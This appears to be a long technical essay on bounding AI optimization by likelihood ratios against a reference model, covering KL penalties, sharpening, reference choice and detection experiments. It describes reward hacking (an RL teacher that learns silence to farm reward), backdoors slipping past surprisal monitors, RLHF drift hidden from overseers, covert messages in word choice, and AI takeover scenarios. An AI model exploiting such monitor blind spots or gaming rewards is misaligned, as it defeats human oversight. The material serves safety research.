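| Heavy | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.22 |
| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0004 |
| Light | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9.9 |
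| Light | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires almost no KL divergence. Raising c as well would make the average reward arbitrarily high while keeping the divergence tiny. With the light tail, no system can raise the average by 10 without a KL divergence of at least about 7 bits.

If the extreme rewards come from errors in the proxy, they don't raise the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the true value is light-tailed, a small KL keeps its average close to the reference's. A system can therefore have an enormous proxy reward, almost no divergence, and a true value no better than the starting model's, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. A ratio cap would rule out these systems, because the two heavy-tailed rows require log-ratios of 23 and 43 bits.

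The theorem shows that such systems exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that KL and reward both grow large under an ordinary penalty, in which case the true value may grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Once a model earns most of its reward from rare exploits, it can gain more by making them more extreme and stay within the budget by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

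They also proved that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty raises the true value without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their counterexamples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but they occur only when the true value is mediocre. Selecting for very high proxy reward then selects mediocre outputs.

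To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would take about 19 bits of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are fairly good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but a stronger search might find worse sequences. They also suggest that heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true value, so that answers with large errors also tended to be bad.

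In the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the online version of the result, a reader asked why the error should have a heavier tail than the true value. The respondent answered that reward hacking often reaches very high scores, and that most metrics work only because people notice when they fail and fix them. The respondent conceded that errors might be smaller if the reward model were as capable as the system and kept learning from new data.

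One remedy is to bound the reward, which restores the ratio cap of the ideal Q. But a bounded reward would give a stock-trading agent no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* also suggests replacing KL with another measure of divergence. Aminian and colleagues describe earlier work that uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the likelihood ratio instead of its logarithm and therefore reacts much more strongly to extreme ratios. If the average ratio may be at most 2.9, a one-in-a-million disaster can happen at most about 0.14% of the time, compared with 10% under the KL limit and three in a million under the ratio cap.

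### When optimization makes outputs more ordinary

A system can also diverge from the reference by making the reference's likely outputs even more likely. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, squaring the probability of every sequence of thirty flips and rescaling gives a new coin that lands heads 98.8% of the time. Over thirty flips, the new coin's KL divergence from the old one is 2.9 bits, but the average surprisal of its sequences under the old coin is only 5.7 bits, down from 14.

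The average surprisal of a system's outputs under the reference equals the system's KL divergence from the reference plus its entropy, which is the outputs' average surprisal under the system's own distribution. When optimization lowers the entropy by more than it raises the divergence, the outputs become more probable under the reference on average. Researchers call this concentration on already likely outputs "sharpening", and several studies suggest that it accounts for much of what reinforcement learning does to language models.

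Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since the starting model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 especially hard problems it solved on another benchmark. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' reasoning was already probable under the starting models.

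This test roughly measures how much selection a task requires. If the starting model solves a problem once in 128 attempts, making success certain takes 7 bits. Wahi points out that an ordinary language model gives every possible text some probability, so a trained model never produces anything strictly new. Whether an answer was "already present" is therefore better judged by how many attempts the starting model would need to produce it. Yue and colleagues found correct answers within practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

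If training mostly sharpens the starting model's distribution, sampling carefully from that model should achieve much of the improvement. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling* using the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power above one and rescales. Their algorithm repeatedly regenerates an answer from a random point onward and tends to keep the version that is more probable under the starting model. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and beat it on a coding benchmark, without any training or reward.

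Later studies disagree about how much of the improvement comes from the power distribution itself. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) trained models towards it and raised accuracy on one mathematics benchmark by up to 23 percentage points over the untrained model at the same sampling temperature. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, also trained models to match it, but found that the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks. They concluded that the benefit comes from extracting answers to which the starting model already assigns high probability, and that matching the power distribution closely is unnecessary. On both accounts, moving towards the reference's more probable answers can raise accuracy.

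However, likelihood alone is a poor training goal, because a system that maximizes it would return the single most probable text every time. In experiments with 3-billion-parameter models, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) found that reinforcement learning towards likelihood was highly unstable, although sharpening by sampling could compete with training on the task reward.

Developers can also choose how much to sharpen. Matrenok and colleagues proved that rewarding a model if any of k attempts succeeds is equivalent to ordinary training with the reward multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the success rate the best Q reaches on the problem. With k = 8, the multiplier is about 3.8 for a problem with a 10% success rate and less than one in a million at 90%. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the model concentrate further on problems it already solves.

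Because of sharpening, an overseer whose alarm is set for high surprisal can miss heavy optimization, as with the rigged coin flips. Lower surprisal lowers the ceiling on an output's log-ratio, but the ceiling can still be high. If sharpening cut the surprisal of a 200-token reply from 600 bits to 200, the ceiling would still be ten times the 20 bits needed to turn a one-in-a-million backdoor into a certainty.

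## Choosing the reference

The bound for a ratio cap assumes that the reference rarely causes harm, so the bound is only as good as the reference the overseer picks. The five main candidates are a uniform random generator, a body of human writing, a smaller language model, an earlier version of the system itself, and a universal prior over programs, which favours outputs that a short program can print.

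To compare them, suppose the hospital's migration plan is 2,000 characters long and leaves the old administrator account open on the new servers.

| Reference | What it makes improbable | What it lets through | Who could have shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random characters | Every readable plan, good or bad | Gibberish | Whoever chose the alphabet |
| Human writing | Steps no engineer takes, and software newer than the corpus | Common human mistakes | Anyone who publishes text, including users of AI |
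| Smaller model | Steps beyond its ability | Human mistakes and its own | Its developer, and the writers of its training text |
| Earlier version of the system | Whatever later training added | Any goal or habit the system already had | The system's own developer |
| Universal prior | Details with no short description, such as a random password | Any plan that a short program prints | Whoever chose the programming language |

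The plan's score depends heavily on the reference. If the random generator picks every byte value with equal probability, the plan's surprisal is 16,000 bits. At the rates Greene measured on the papal encyclical, its surprisal would be about 1,400 bits under the 600-million-parameter model and 1,100 under the 14-billion-parameter one.

Leaving the account open may be quite ordinary under a human reference. In the earlier example, one working plan in 16 left it open, so a system needed 4 leftover bits to leave it open every time. If human engineers forget to close old accounts in one migration out of four, a system needs only 2 bits.

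### Too weak and too strong

Under the random generator, all competent work looks heavily optimized. An honest plan and a dishonest one both score 16,000 bits. If the generator is restricted to documents that work, a plan in plain English would still look highly selected, because most working documents would contain gibberish wherever it does no damage. A useful cap still has to lie between the bits the task takes and the bits the harm takes, but here both numbers could be in the thousands, and the overseer would have to know each to within a few bits.

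Removing the optimizer leaves no output, rather than random output. If a player walks away from an online game, the game receives no key presses. Without the AI system, the hospital would have no plan. But a reference that produces nothing gives every real plan a probability of zero, so every likelihood ratio is infinite and the scores can't separate good plans from bad ones. A more useful reference for the game would be a player who presses keys out of habit, without trying to win.

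Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, objects that building such a baseline requires first forgetting what one knows about the agent. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict any turn but can predict the arrival. Yudkowsky's measure would compare the friend with someone who turns at random. If there are 20 junctions with three exits each, and only one route arrives on time, the friend scores 32 bits. But the visitor never expected random turns, so to get that baseline they have to remove the friend's skill from their model of the world and keep everything else. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would need a way to detect agents, which is what the measure was supposed to provide.

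People informally set aside what they know about a friend by imagining what a typical person would do in the friend's place. An overseer with a separate reference program has less knowledge to set aside, if the program contains nothing derived from the suspect system.

A reference that is too strong does contain traces of the optimization being measured. Yudkowsky remarked that solutions obvious to a judge earn no credit, and *Measuring Optimization Power* applies this to whole programs. Someone who sees how to write a program that solves many problems will find all its solutions together no more impressive than the program. For the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, the optimization happened once, when they wrote the program, although the machine had to search for good moves in every game. Under a reference as capable as Deep Blue, brilliant moves would look routine, even if they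 also served another purpose.

Suppose the reference draws its output from the suspect system a fraction w of the time, and from a harmless source otherwise. Then the reference's probability P(x) is at least w times the system's probability Q(x) for every output x, so the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) never exceeds 1/w. If w is 1/1,024, a cap of 10 bits excludes none of the system's outputs. The ratio-cap theorem still holds, but its first premise fails, because the reference causes harm at least 1/1,024 as often as the system does.

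### How the encoding changes a score

A uniformly random generator is defined only once its units, such as characters or tokens, are specified. If it picks each character evenly from 26 letters and a space, the nine-letter word "chocolate" has a surprisal of 43 bits. If it picks evenly from 50,000 tokens and "chocolate" is one of them, the surprisal is under 16 bits.

The problem is worse for continuous quantities such as time or voltage. Any single exact value has probability zero, so models of such data give a probability density, which is probability per unit of length or volume. Changing the units can stretch one part of the scale more than another, which changes the relative densities. Suppose a reference takes between one and four hours to copy a terabyte of records, with the same density at every duration. If we record the same jobs in terabytes per hour instead, the slow jobs are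 packed more closely at the low end of the scale, and the four-hour job has 16 times the density of the one-hour job. The surprisal calculated from these densities is now 4 bits higher for the one-hour job than for the four-hour job, although the two were equal before and the jobs are the same.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that re-encoding data can change its densities almost without limit. Under mild conditions, one can pick any positive score for each point and find a reversible encoding in which the densities equal those scores. The construction stretches one coordinate wherever the density is too high and compresses it wherever the density is too low. Even if the encoded data must follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, a further reversible encoding in two or more dimensions can swap the densities of an ordinary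 point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

Their example is an image made mostly of nearly black pixels, with a few white ones. The near-black pixels spread over a range of colours 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, so both kinds have the same density. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a perfect density model would flag neither kind and would single out one particular shade of dark grey.

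A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because re-encoding multiplies both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh note that scoring by density alone amounts to using such a ratio with a uniform distribution as the second density, which is a hidden choice of background. An explicit ratio makes the choice visible, but someone still has to guess how the anomalies are distributed.

Text is discrete, and a reversible re-encoding leaves the probability of each text unchanged, but which texts count as the same output is still arbitrary. If the hospital's document scores 1,400 bits under the small model, most of them may come from the wording. An overseer who treats all documents with the same technical steps as one plan might get 10 bits instead. Grouping documents this way would be better for finding a forgotten account, but worse if the system can pass a message in its choice of synonyms. Le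 Lan and Dinh point to tokenization and even the choice of language as similar decisions. The overseer therefore has to justify the representation as well as the reference.

### A universal prior and n bits of output

A universal prior seems to avoid the arbitrary choice of background. It defines an output's probability as the chance that a fixed computer prints it when running a program made of random coin flips. A plan that an n-bit program can print has a probability of at least 2^-n. Randomness deficiency used similar weights for Q, so a simple pattern in an output increased the deficiency. If we use them for P instead, the simplest outputs become the most probable and therefore score as the least optimized.

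A quantilizer with this reference behaves much like an optimizer that may return only plans with descriptions of at most n bits. Let q be 2^-n, and let x be the best plan with a description that short. The plans at least as good as x have a total probability of at least 2^-n, since x alone has that much. The top fraction q of the ranking therefore contains only plans at least as good as x, and the quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimizer.

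The converse needs a few more bits. A fixed pseudorandom generator can produce a long list of samples from the reference. Each sample has probability 2^-n of being in the top 2^-n fraction, so the first 8 × 2^n samples almost certainly include one from that fraction. An optimizer can specify that sample by its position in the list, which takes about n + 3 bits, plus a constant for the generator and a little extra to mark where the number ends. With that many bits, the optimizer does about as well as the quantilizer.

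Under a universal prior, a limit on optimization is roughly a limit on output length. Such a limit does little for safety if short outputs can be dangerous. Twenty bits can describe very little, but a few thousand might be enough for a program that searches through all plans and carries out the one with the highest stated utility. A limit high enough to allow useful work could therefore also allow such a program.

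The converse argument works for any reference that a program can sample from. In each case, it describes the system from the section on caps that could only choose among the reference's drafts. The choice of reference changes what the bits can express. Ten bits select one of 1,024 ordinary drafts if the reference is a small language model, but they specify a 10-bit program if it is a universal prior.

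### Imitating people who can be trusted

Nobody can run a universal prior exactly, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a good imitator of human behaviour may share its weakness. The title refers to the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, which keeps an agent's behaviour close to that of people the designers trust. Nobody knows the true distribution of those people's behaviour, so the designers train a model to imitate them and limit the agent's KL divergence from that model.

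A small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the people. Suppose the people never delete a backup and the imitator does so once in 1,000 actions. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the people. Training hardly discourages this error, since it mainly penalizes an imitator for giving too little probability to what people do. Putting 0.1% of its probability on deletions raises the imitator's training loss by about 0.0014 bits per action.

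Cohen and colleagues study an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the people it imitates choose their actions. Each hypothesis starts with weight 2^-L, where L is the length of its program in bits, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. The imitator's own distribution is the weighted average of the hypotheses' distributions.

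Their theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time. Let E be any event that has not occurred before, such as the first request of the year 2030. Once E occurs, there is a way of acting that earns nearly the maximum reward and has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about Δ bits. Here Δ is the combined length of a description of E, a description of the reward, one number that fixes how much reward to aim for, and a small constant. The proof has four steps:

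1. Every hypothesis about the people has a twin, which makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts reward-maximizing actions.
2. The twin's program is only Δ bits longer, so its starting weight is at least 2^-Δ times the original's.
3. Before E, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When E occurs, about a fraction 2^-Δ of the imitator's weight is therefore on reward maximization, and an agent that acts this way diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits.

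This is the earlier calculation with w equal to 2^-Δ. It limits the likelihood ratio of every possible course of action, not just the average, so replacing the KL limit with a ratio cap would not help unless the cap were below about Δ bits. The agent also incurs this divergence only once, so if Δ is 50 bits and the agent goes on to take a million actions, its average divergence is 0.00005 bits per action.

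More data does help in one way, because the remaining unprecedented events take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this by comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in your second month of life. Developers of self-driving cars likewise keep encountering new road conditions, despite their enormous datasets.

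The theorem matters most if the reward is imperfect, so that getting nearly all of it requires something like seizing control of how it is assigned. The theorem also assumes that the number fixing the target has a short description. The agent can choose its target to make this number simple, though it may get less reward by doing so.

#### A silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on a sentiment model's rating of how positive the reply was. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and by design the agent could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation,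 set at either 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits).

With the larger budget, the teacher learned to write nothing, the student wrote nothing back, and the agent received half a point each time. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. With the smaller budget, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy and only partly succeeded. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose the untrained model's teacher over the larger-budget agent's 89% of the time and over the smaller-budget agent's 85% of the time.

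Cohen and colleagues also tested longer conversations with the same total divergence budgets. With the smaller budget, the teacher gave empty replies about as often as in shorter conversations, and with the larger budget it gave them more often. If damage depended on the divergence per token, the teacher should have behaved more normally, because the same budget was spread over more tokens. A per-token budget is therefore a poor guide to how far an agent can depart from normal behavior.

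Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind would have such a silent teacher, though they did not count such conversations. If they are right, the agent was further from the people behind the training data than from Mixtral. The result comes from one language model, one reward and six agents (they discarded a seventh that had learned too little). A simpler explanation for much of it may be that language models tend to continue whatever pattern a text has begun. Silence was a simple strategy, but not because it earned the most reward, so the experiment didn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is easy to describe.

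In the online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader said that keeping an AI close to human behaviour works only until you want it to do something you couldn't do. Another wondered whether imitation is more limited than reward, since anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Someone replied that reward extends further, because a person might gladly reward an AI for curing malaria even if they would not have taken the same steps themselves. In a third comment, a reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested checking outputs at several scales, since a conversation can look normal token by token and very strange in summary, but nobody in the thread had tested this.

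#### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different imitator, which is meant to avoid anything the trusted people might not do. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about those people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns it. Suppose one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 70% and 30%. The imitator uses 70% and 10%, and asks a person for help the remaining 20% of the time.

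If the set contains the true model of the people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do, and it gives zero probability to any action they would never take. Every likelihood ratio against the imitator is therefore at least as high as the ratio against the people, so a limit on divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the limit the designers wanted. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, an earlier paper by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda, introduced this imitator and proved that its requests for help quickly become rarer.

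However, nobody knows how to build one efficiently. The exact version is intractable, and where a catastrophe is possible, Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximating it with a handful of models, because the handful might not include the hypothesis that matters. The method would also hold back an agent whose best ideas would never have occurred to people.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

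A language model trained on human writing is an appealing reference because it ranks outcomes by how likely they are. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* gives the example of asking such a model for a lot of paperclips. The most likely way to get them is to buy them at a shop, so the model describes a shopping trip rather than a machine that turns the world into paperclips.

This fails for things that people rarely achieve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, whose player would almost certainly have been a great human in 1990 and a computer by 2022. Suppose one document in 1,000 has an AI author, and a proof of a certain quality appears in half of the AI-written documents but only one in a million of the human-written ones. Given such a proof, the odds are about 500 to 1 that an AI wrote it.

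An overseer who samples from the reference until an output passes a demanding test would then get mostly imitations of AI authors. These samples have zero leftover bits, so the danger comes entirely from the reference.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument about a plan to have a language model predict future research on AI safety. If someone asks for an essay that Wentworth will publish in 2050, a sufficiently good model might conclude that AI will have taken over by then, and write what such an AI would publish under Wentworth's name. The danger grows as the request becomes less probable. If the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of solving the problem, asking for a world with a solution takes 5 bits. If the chance is one in a million, it takes 20 bits, and ruling out an AI takeover is no longer enough, because the remaining worlds may be ones where a nuclear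 war or an asteroid came first, and few of them contain researchers working in peace. Imitating humans can therefore supply only a limited number of bits. Wentworth still considered the plan the best of the simple ones, and advised asking for work from the near future.

One reader replied that improbable requests need not be dangerous. A month of weather with rain on the 14th, sun on the 15th and rain again on the 16th may be a one-in-a-billion sequence, yet every day of it is ordinary. An AI that controlled the weather would have no more reason to pick that sequence than any other, so the likelihood ratio provides no evidence of such an AI. The reader then imagined weather chosen to change voter turnout and elect politicians who would regulate AI strictly. A weather controller with political aims might well pick that weather, and the reader conceded that a model could start to treat it as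 evidence of such a controller. Improbability under human authorship becomes a problem when some other author would explain the output much better.

This becomes more likely as AI systems write more of what people publish, because the share of AI-written text in the training data rises. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes an early sign. A version of GPT-3.5 wrote an essay on the future of AI and, when prompted to complete the words "This article was written by" at the end, answered "an AI writer". That model had been further trained on instructions, which may have encouraged it to present itself as an AI.

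Using only text from before capable language models existed would remove most AI authors from the data. It would also make every mention of newer software improbable, and the hospital's plan would probably contain many. The model's hypotheses could still include AI authors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a model can predict a malicious superintelligence without having seen examples of one, as long as it can understand that one could exist.

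### Smaller models and earlier versions

A smaller model has less capacity to imagine such authors. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* goes further and says it is reasonable to assume that models like GPT-3 are not secretly pursuing goals of their own, partly because if they were and nobody had noticed, the situation would probably be hopeless anyway. That is a reason to act on the assumption more than evidence for it. Small size also doesn't guarantee independence. If a developer trains the small model on the suspect system's outputs, the system's habits become ordinary under the reference. The other cost is that hard tasks become very improbable, as they do under a random generator, though to a lesser degree. (How a model's size affects its usefulness as a detector is a matter for the next section.)

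The usual reference in RLHF is an earlier version of the same system. It suits a developer who wants to know what the latest training changed, but it can't show what the earlier version already did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact formula for how the ideal system under a KL penalty differs from its starting model. The share of outputs with some trait changes by the covariance, under the starting model, between the trait and e^(R/β), divided by Z, where R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the starting model's average of e^(R/β). A trait therefore becomes more common if it already tends to occur in the starting model's high-reward outputs.

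Suppose the starting model leaves the old account open in 20% of its plans, and these plans score one point higher because they are shorter. With β equal to 1, training raises their share to 40%, with a KL divergence of 0.16 bits. If the developer then uses the new model as the reference and trains again, the share rises to 65%, and after a third round to 83%. Each round's KL divergence from its own reference is below 0.2 bits, so an overseer who always compares the system with its latest predecessor would see three small changes.

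Keeping the original version as the reference avoids this drift, but the limit has to be loose. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that a model can get close to the best possible reward only if the penalty for leaving its starting model is weak, and a weak penalty also lets the model move far in bad directions. In the paper's worst case, the penalty starts to pull the model back only after the model has become exponentially less likely to give the best responses.

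An overseer who can't decide between several references can borrow the idea behind the cautious imitator and give each output the lowest probability it has under any of them. A ratio cap against this minimum is also a cap against every reference, so the guarantee holds if even one of them rarely causes harm, and the overseer doesn't need to know which. Averaging the references would not achieve this, because an output that one bad reference makes likely would still have a fairly high average probability. The drawback of the minimum is that its probabilities add up to less than one. If they add up to 1/8, no system can satisfy a cap below 3 bits, and the more the references differ, the higher the cap has to be for any system to satisfy it.

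## What detection experiments show about likelihood scores

An overseer who scores outputs against a weak reference expects the suspicious ones to be improbable. Researchers have tested similar scores on easier problems, where they knew the right answers. Improbability failed to identify unfamiliar images, and AI-written text scored as more probable than human writing, the opposite of what the overseer would expect. Improbability was much better at detecting strings that an automated search had optimized to manipulate a language model.

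### Unfamiliar images with high likelihood

A generative image model assigns a probability to every possible image, so a natural way to find unfamiliar images is to look for low probabilities. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. The model gave pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, a higher likelihood than new photographs of dogs and trucks, even though its training data contained no house numbers.

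The new photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. Each image has 3,072 of these values, so the average house number had about 3,300 fewer bits of surprisal than the average new photograph. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits (2.958 bits per dimension for clothing and 1.833 for digits). Two other kinds of generative model also showed the same pattern.

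Likelihood scores fail to flag unfamiliar images when those images are simpler than the ones the model was trained on. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did give photographs a lower likelihood, as one would hope. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, thirty heads in a row has less surprisal than a typical run of thirty flips.

### Dividing by a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blamed the background. Most of a clothing or digit picture is black, and black pixels next to other black pixels are easy to predict. The share of black pixels in a picture had a correlation of 0.85 with its likelihood, and digit pictures have more black in them. Their remedy was a ratio:

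1. Train a model on the familiar images.
2. Replace a random share of the pixel values in those images, usually 10% to 20%, with other values. This damages the objects but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. Train a second model of the same design on the damaged images.
3. Score a new image by the logarithm of its probability under the first model divided by its probability under the second. A low score marks the image as foreign.

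If both models predict the background equally well, the background cancels and only the objects count.

Ren and colleagues measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They also tested the method on DNA fragments, using ten groups of bacteria known before 2011 as familiar data and 60 groups discovered after 2016 as foreign data.

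| Familiar data | Foreign data | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.091 | 0.996 |
| Photographs | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.931 |
| Known bacteria | Later discoveries | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The two image results are striking, but Ren and colleagues used a set of foreign data, separate from the one in the final test, to decide how much damage to do in step 2 and how to train the background model. An overseer looking for hidden goals would have no such data for making these choices.

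*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objected that the method needs a second model and two extra settings, and that both models must capture the background equally well. It proposed correcting for each image's complexity instead. In practice, the correction uses the image's compressed size, which makes it closely related to randomness deficiency.

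Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, retested the ratio and the complexity correction on a model of the same general type as Glow. The ratio's AUROC was only 0.666 on clothing against digits. On photographs against house numbers it was 0.299, still worse than guessing. The ratio also did worse than likelihood alone on cases that had been easy. With house numbers as the familiar data and photographs as the unfamiliar data, likelihood alone scored 0.987 and the ratio scored 0.302. The complexity correction did better than the ratio on both pairs, but its score of 0.771 in this easy case was also below that of likelihood alone.

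A calculation in *Resultant* (2024) helps explain this. Dividing by a background model's likelihood widens the average gap in log-likelihood only if the background model gives foreign data a higher average log-likelihood than familiar data. When house numbers are the familiar data, the background model probably gives photographs a low likelihood too, so the division removes the difference that made them easy to detect.

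### High density and little probability

A model trained on photographs never generates house numbers, even though it gives them a high likelihood. Kamkari and colleagues explain this by the difference between density and probability. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability evenly over a one-metre line, and the other 0.1% evenly over another line a tenth of a millimetre long. The density on the short line is ten times as high, so any point there has ten times the likelihood of a point on the long line, but only about one sample in 1,000 will land there. Simple images such as house numbers occupy a similarly small region, because there are few ways for them to vary.

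Kamkari and colleagues therefore use two thresholds. They flag an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but the model's density allows few directions of variation around it. This raised the score for photographs against house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936 and left the reverse case at 0.987. Diffusion models, a newer type of image generator, also needed both thresholds. With likelihood alone, one scored 0.064 on the same test.

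Another approach flags likelihoods that are unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tested this on batches of images and found cases where it could not work. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to the typical value than that of new faces, so no threshold could have rejected the photographs and kept the faces.

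Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the methods fail because they address a question other than whether an item is foreign. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an item is foreign depend on its probability among foreign items divided by its probability among familiar ones. A model of the familiar data gives only the second probability, and the ratio generally can't be determined from that alone.

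They illustrate this with points on a line. Familiar points follow a bell curve centred on 0, foreign points follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar points gives −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although foreign points are hardly ever found near −2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks the points from left to right, which is the best possible order for separating the two groups, and its AUROC is 0.92.

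Real models show the same tension. Li and colleagues deliberately made a model of image features fit the familiar data less and less well, and its detection of foreign images steadily improved. An overseer who makes the reference predict ordinary outputs as well as possible may therefore end up with a worse detector.

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood alone is the best possible score in one case, when the foreign data are uniformly distributed. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's remark that plain density scoring implicitly assumes a uniform alternative. The house numbers were far from uniformly distributed, so the result does not apply to them.

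*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still lists likelihood as an unreliable indicator for this task. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the background ratio as much more effective than likelihood alone but not a full solution, because the user first has to identify the background statistics and train a model of them.

### Why AI-written text looks ordinary

The simplest detector of AI-written text computes the text's log-perplexity, which is its average surprisal per token under a language model. It classifies the text as machine-written if the log-perplexity is below a threshold.

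Likelihood-based detectors flag text that is too probable, the opposite of what an overseer looking for improbable outputs would expect. A language model samples from its own probabilities, and models trained on similar data have similar probabilities. People choose words for reasons that a model often can't predict. The further training described under sharpening probably widens the gap in probability between machine and human text. *DACTYL* (2025), which tests detectors on AI-written text, has to multiply one popular score by −1 so that a higher number indicates machine-written text.

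In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured how often a language model assigns higher average log-probability to its own text than to human text. They compared human news articles with articles of the same length by five models. Plain log-probability had an average AUROC of 0.83, which means that a randomly chosen machine article scores higher than a randomly chosen human one 83% of the time. For stories written from a short prompt, the figure was 95%.

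Perplexity fails to identify machine text when the topic is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara (a large rodent) that is an astrophysicist. The reply is quite predictable given that request, but a detector is normally given only the reply, where "capybara" and "astrophysicist" in the same sentence are very surprising. The reply's log-perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a plain perplexity detector would attribute it to a person.

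### DetectGPT and Binoculars

DetectGPT gets around the topic by comparing a text with slightly altered versions of itself:

1. A second model blanks out two-word spans until about 15% of the text is gone, and fills the gaps with plausible words. It does this 100 times, giving 100 rewrites.
2. The scoring model computes the log-probability of the original and of each rewrite.
3. The score is the original's log-probability minus the average for the rewrites, adjusted for how much the rewrites vary. A high score indicates a machine.

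Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine's text has a surprisal of 500 bits and its rewrites average 530. A human text on a stranger topic has a surprisal of 650 bits, and its rewrites average 652. Rewriting therefore adds an average of 30 bits to the machine's text and 2 bits to the human text. The strange topic has little effect on these differences because the rewrites share it. The idea is that a machine's text tends to sit near a local peak of probability, so most small changes make it less probable, while changes to a human text may make it more or less probable.

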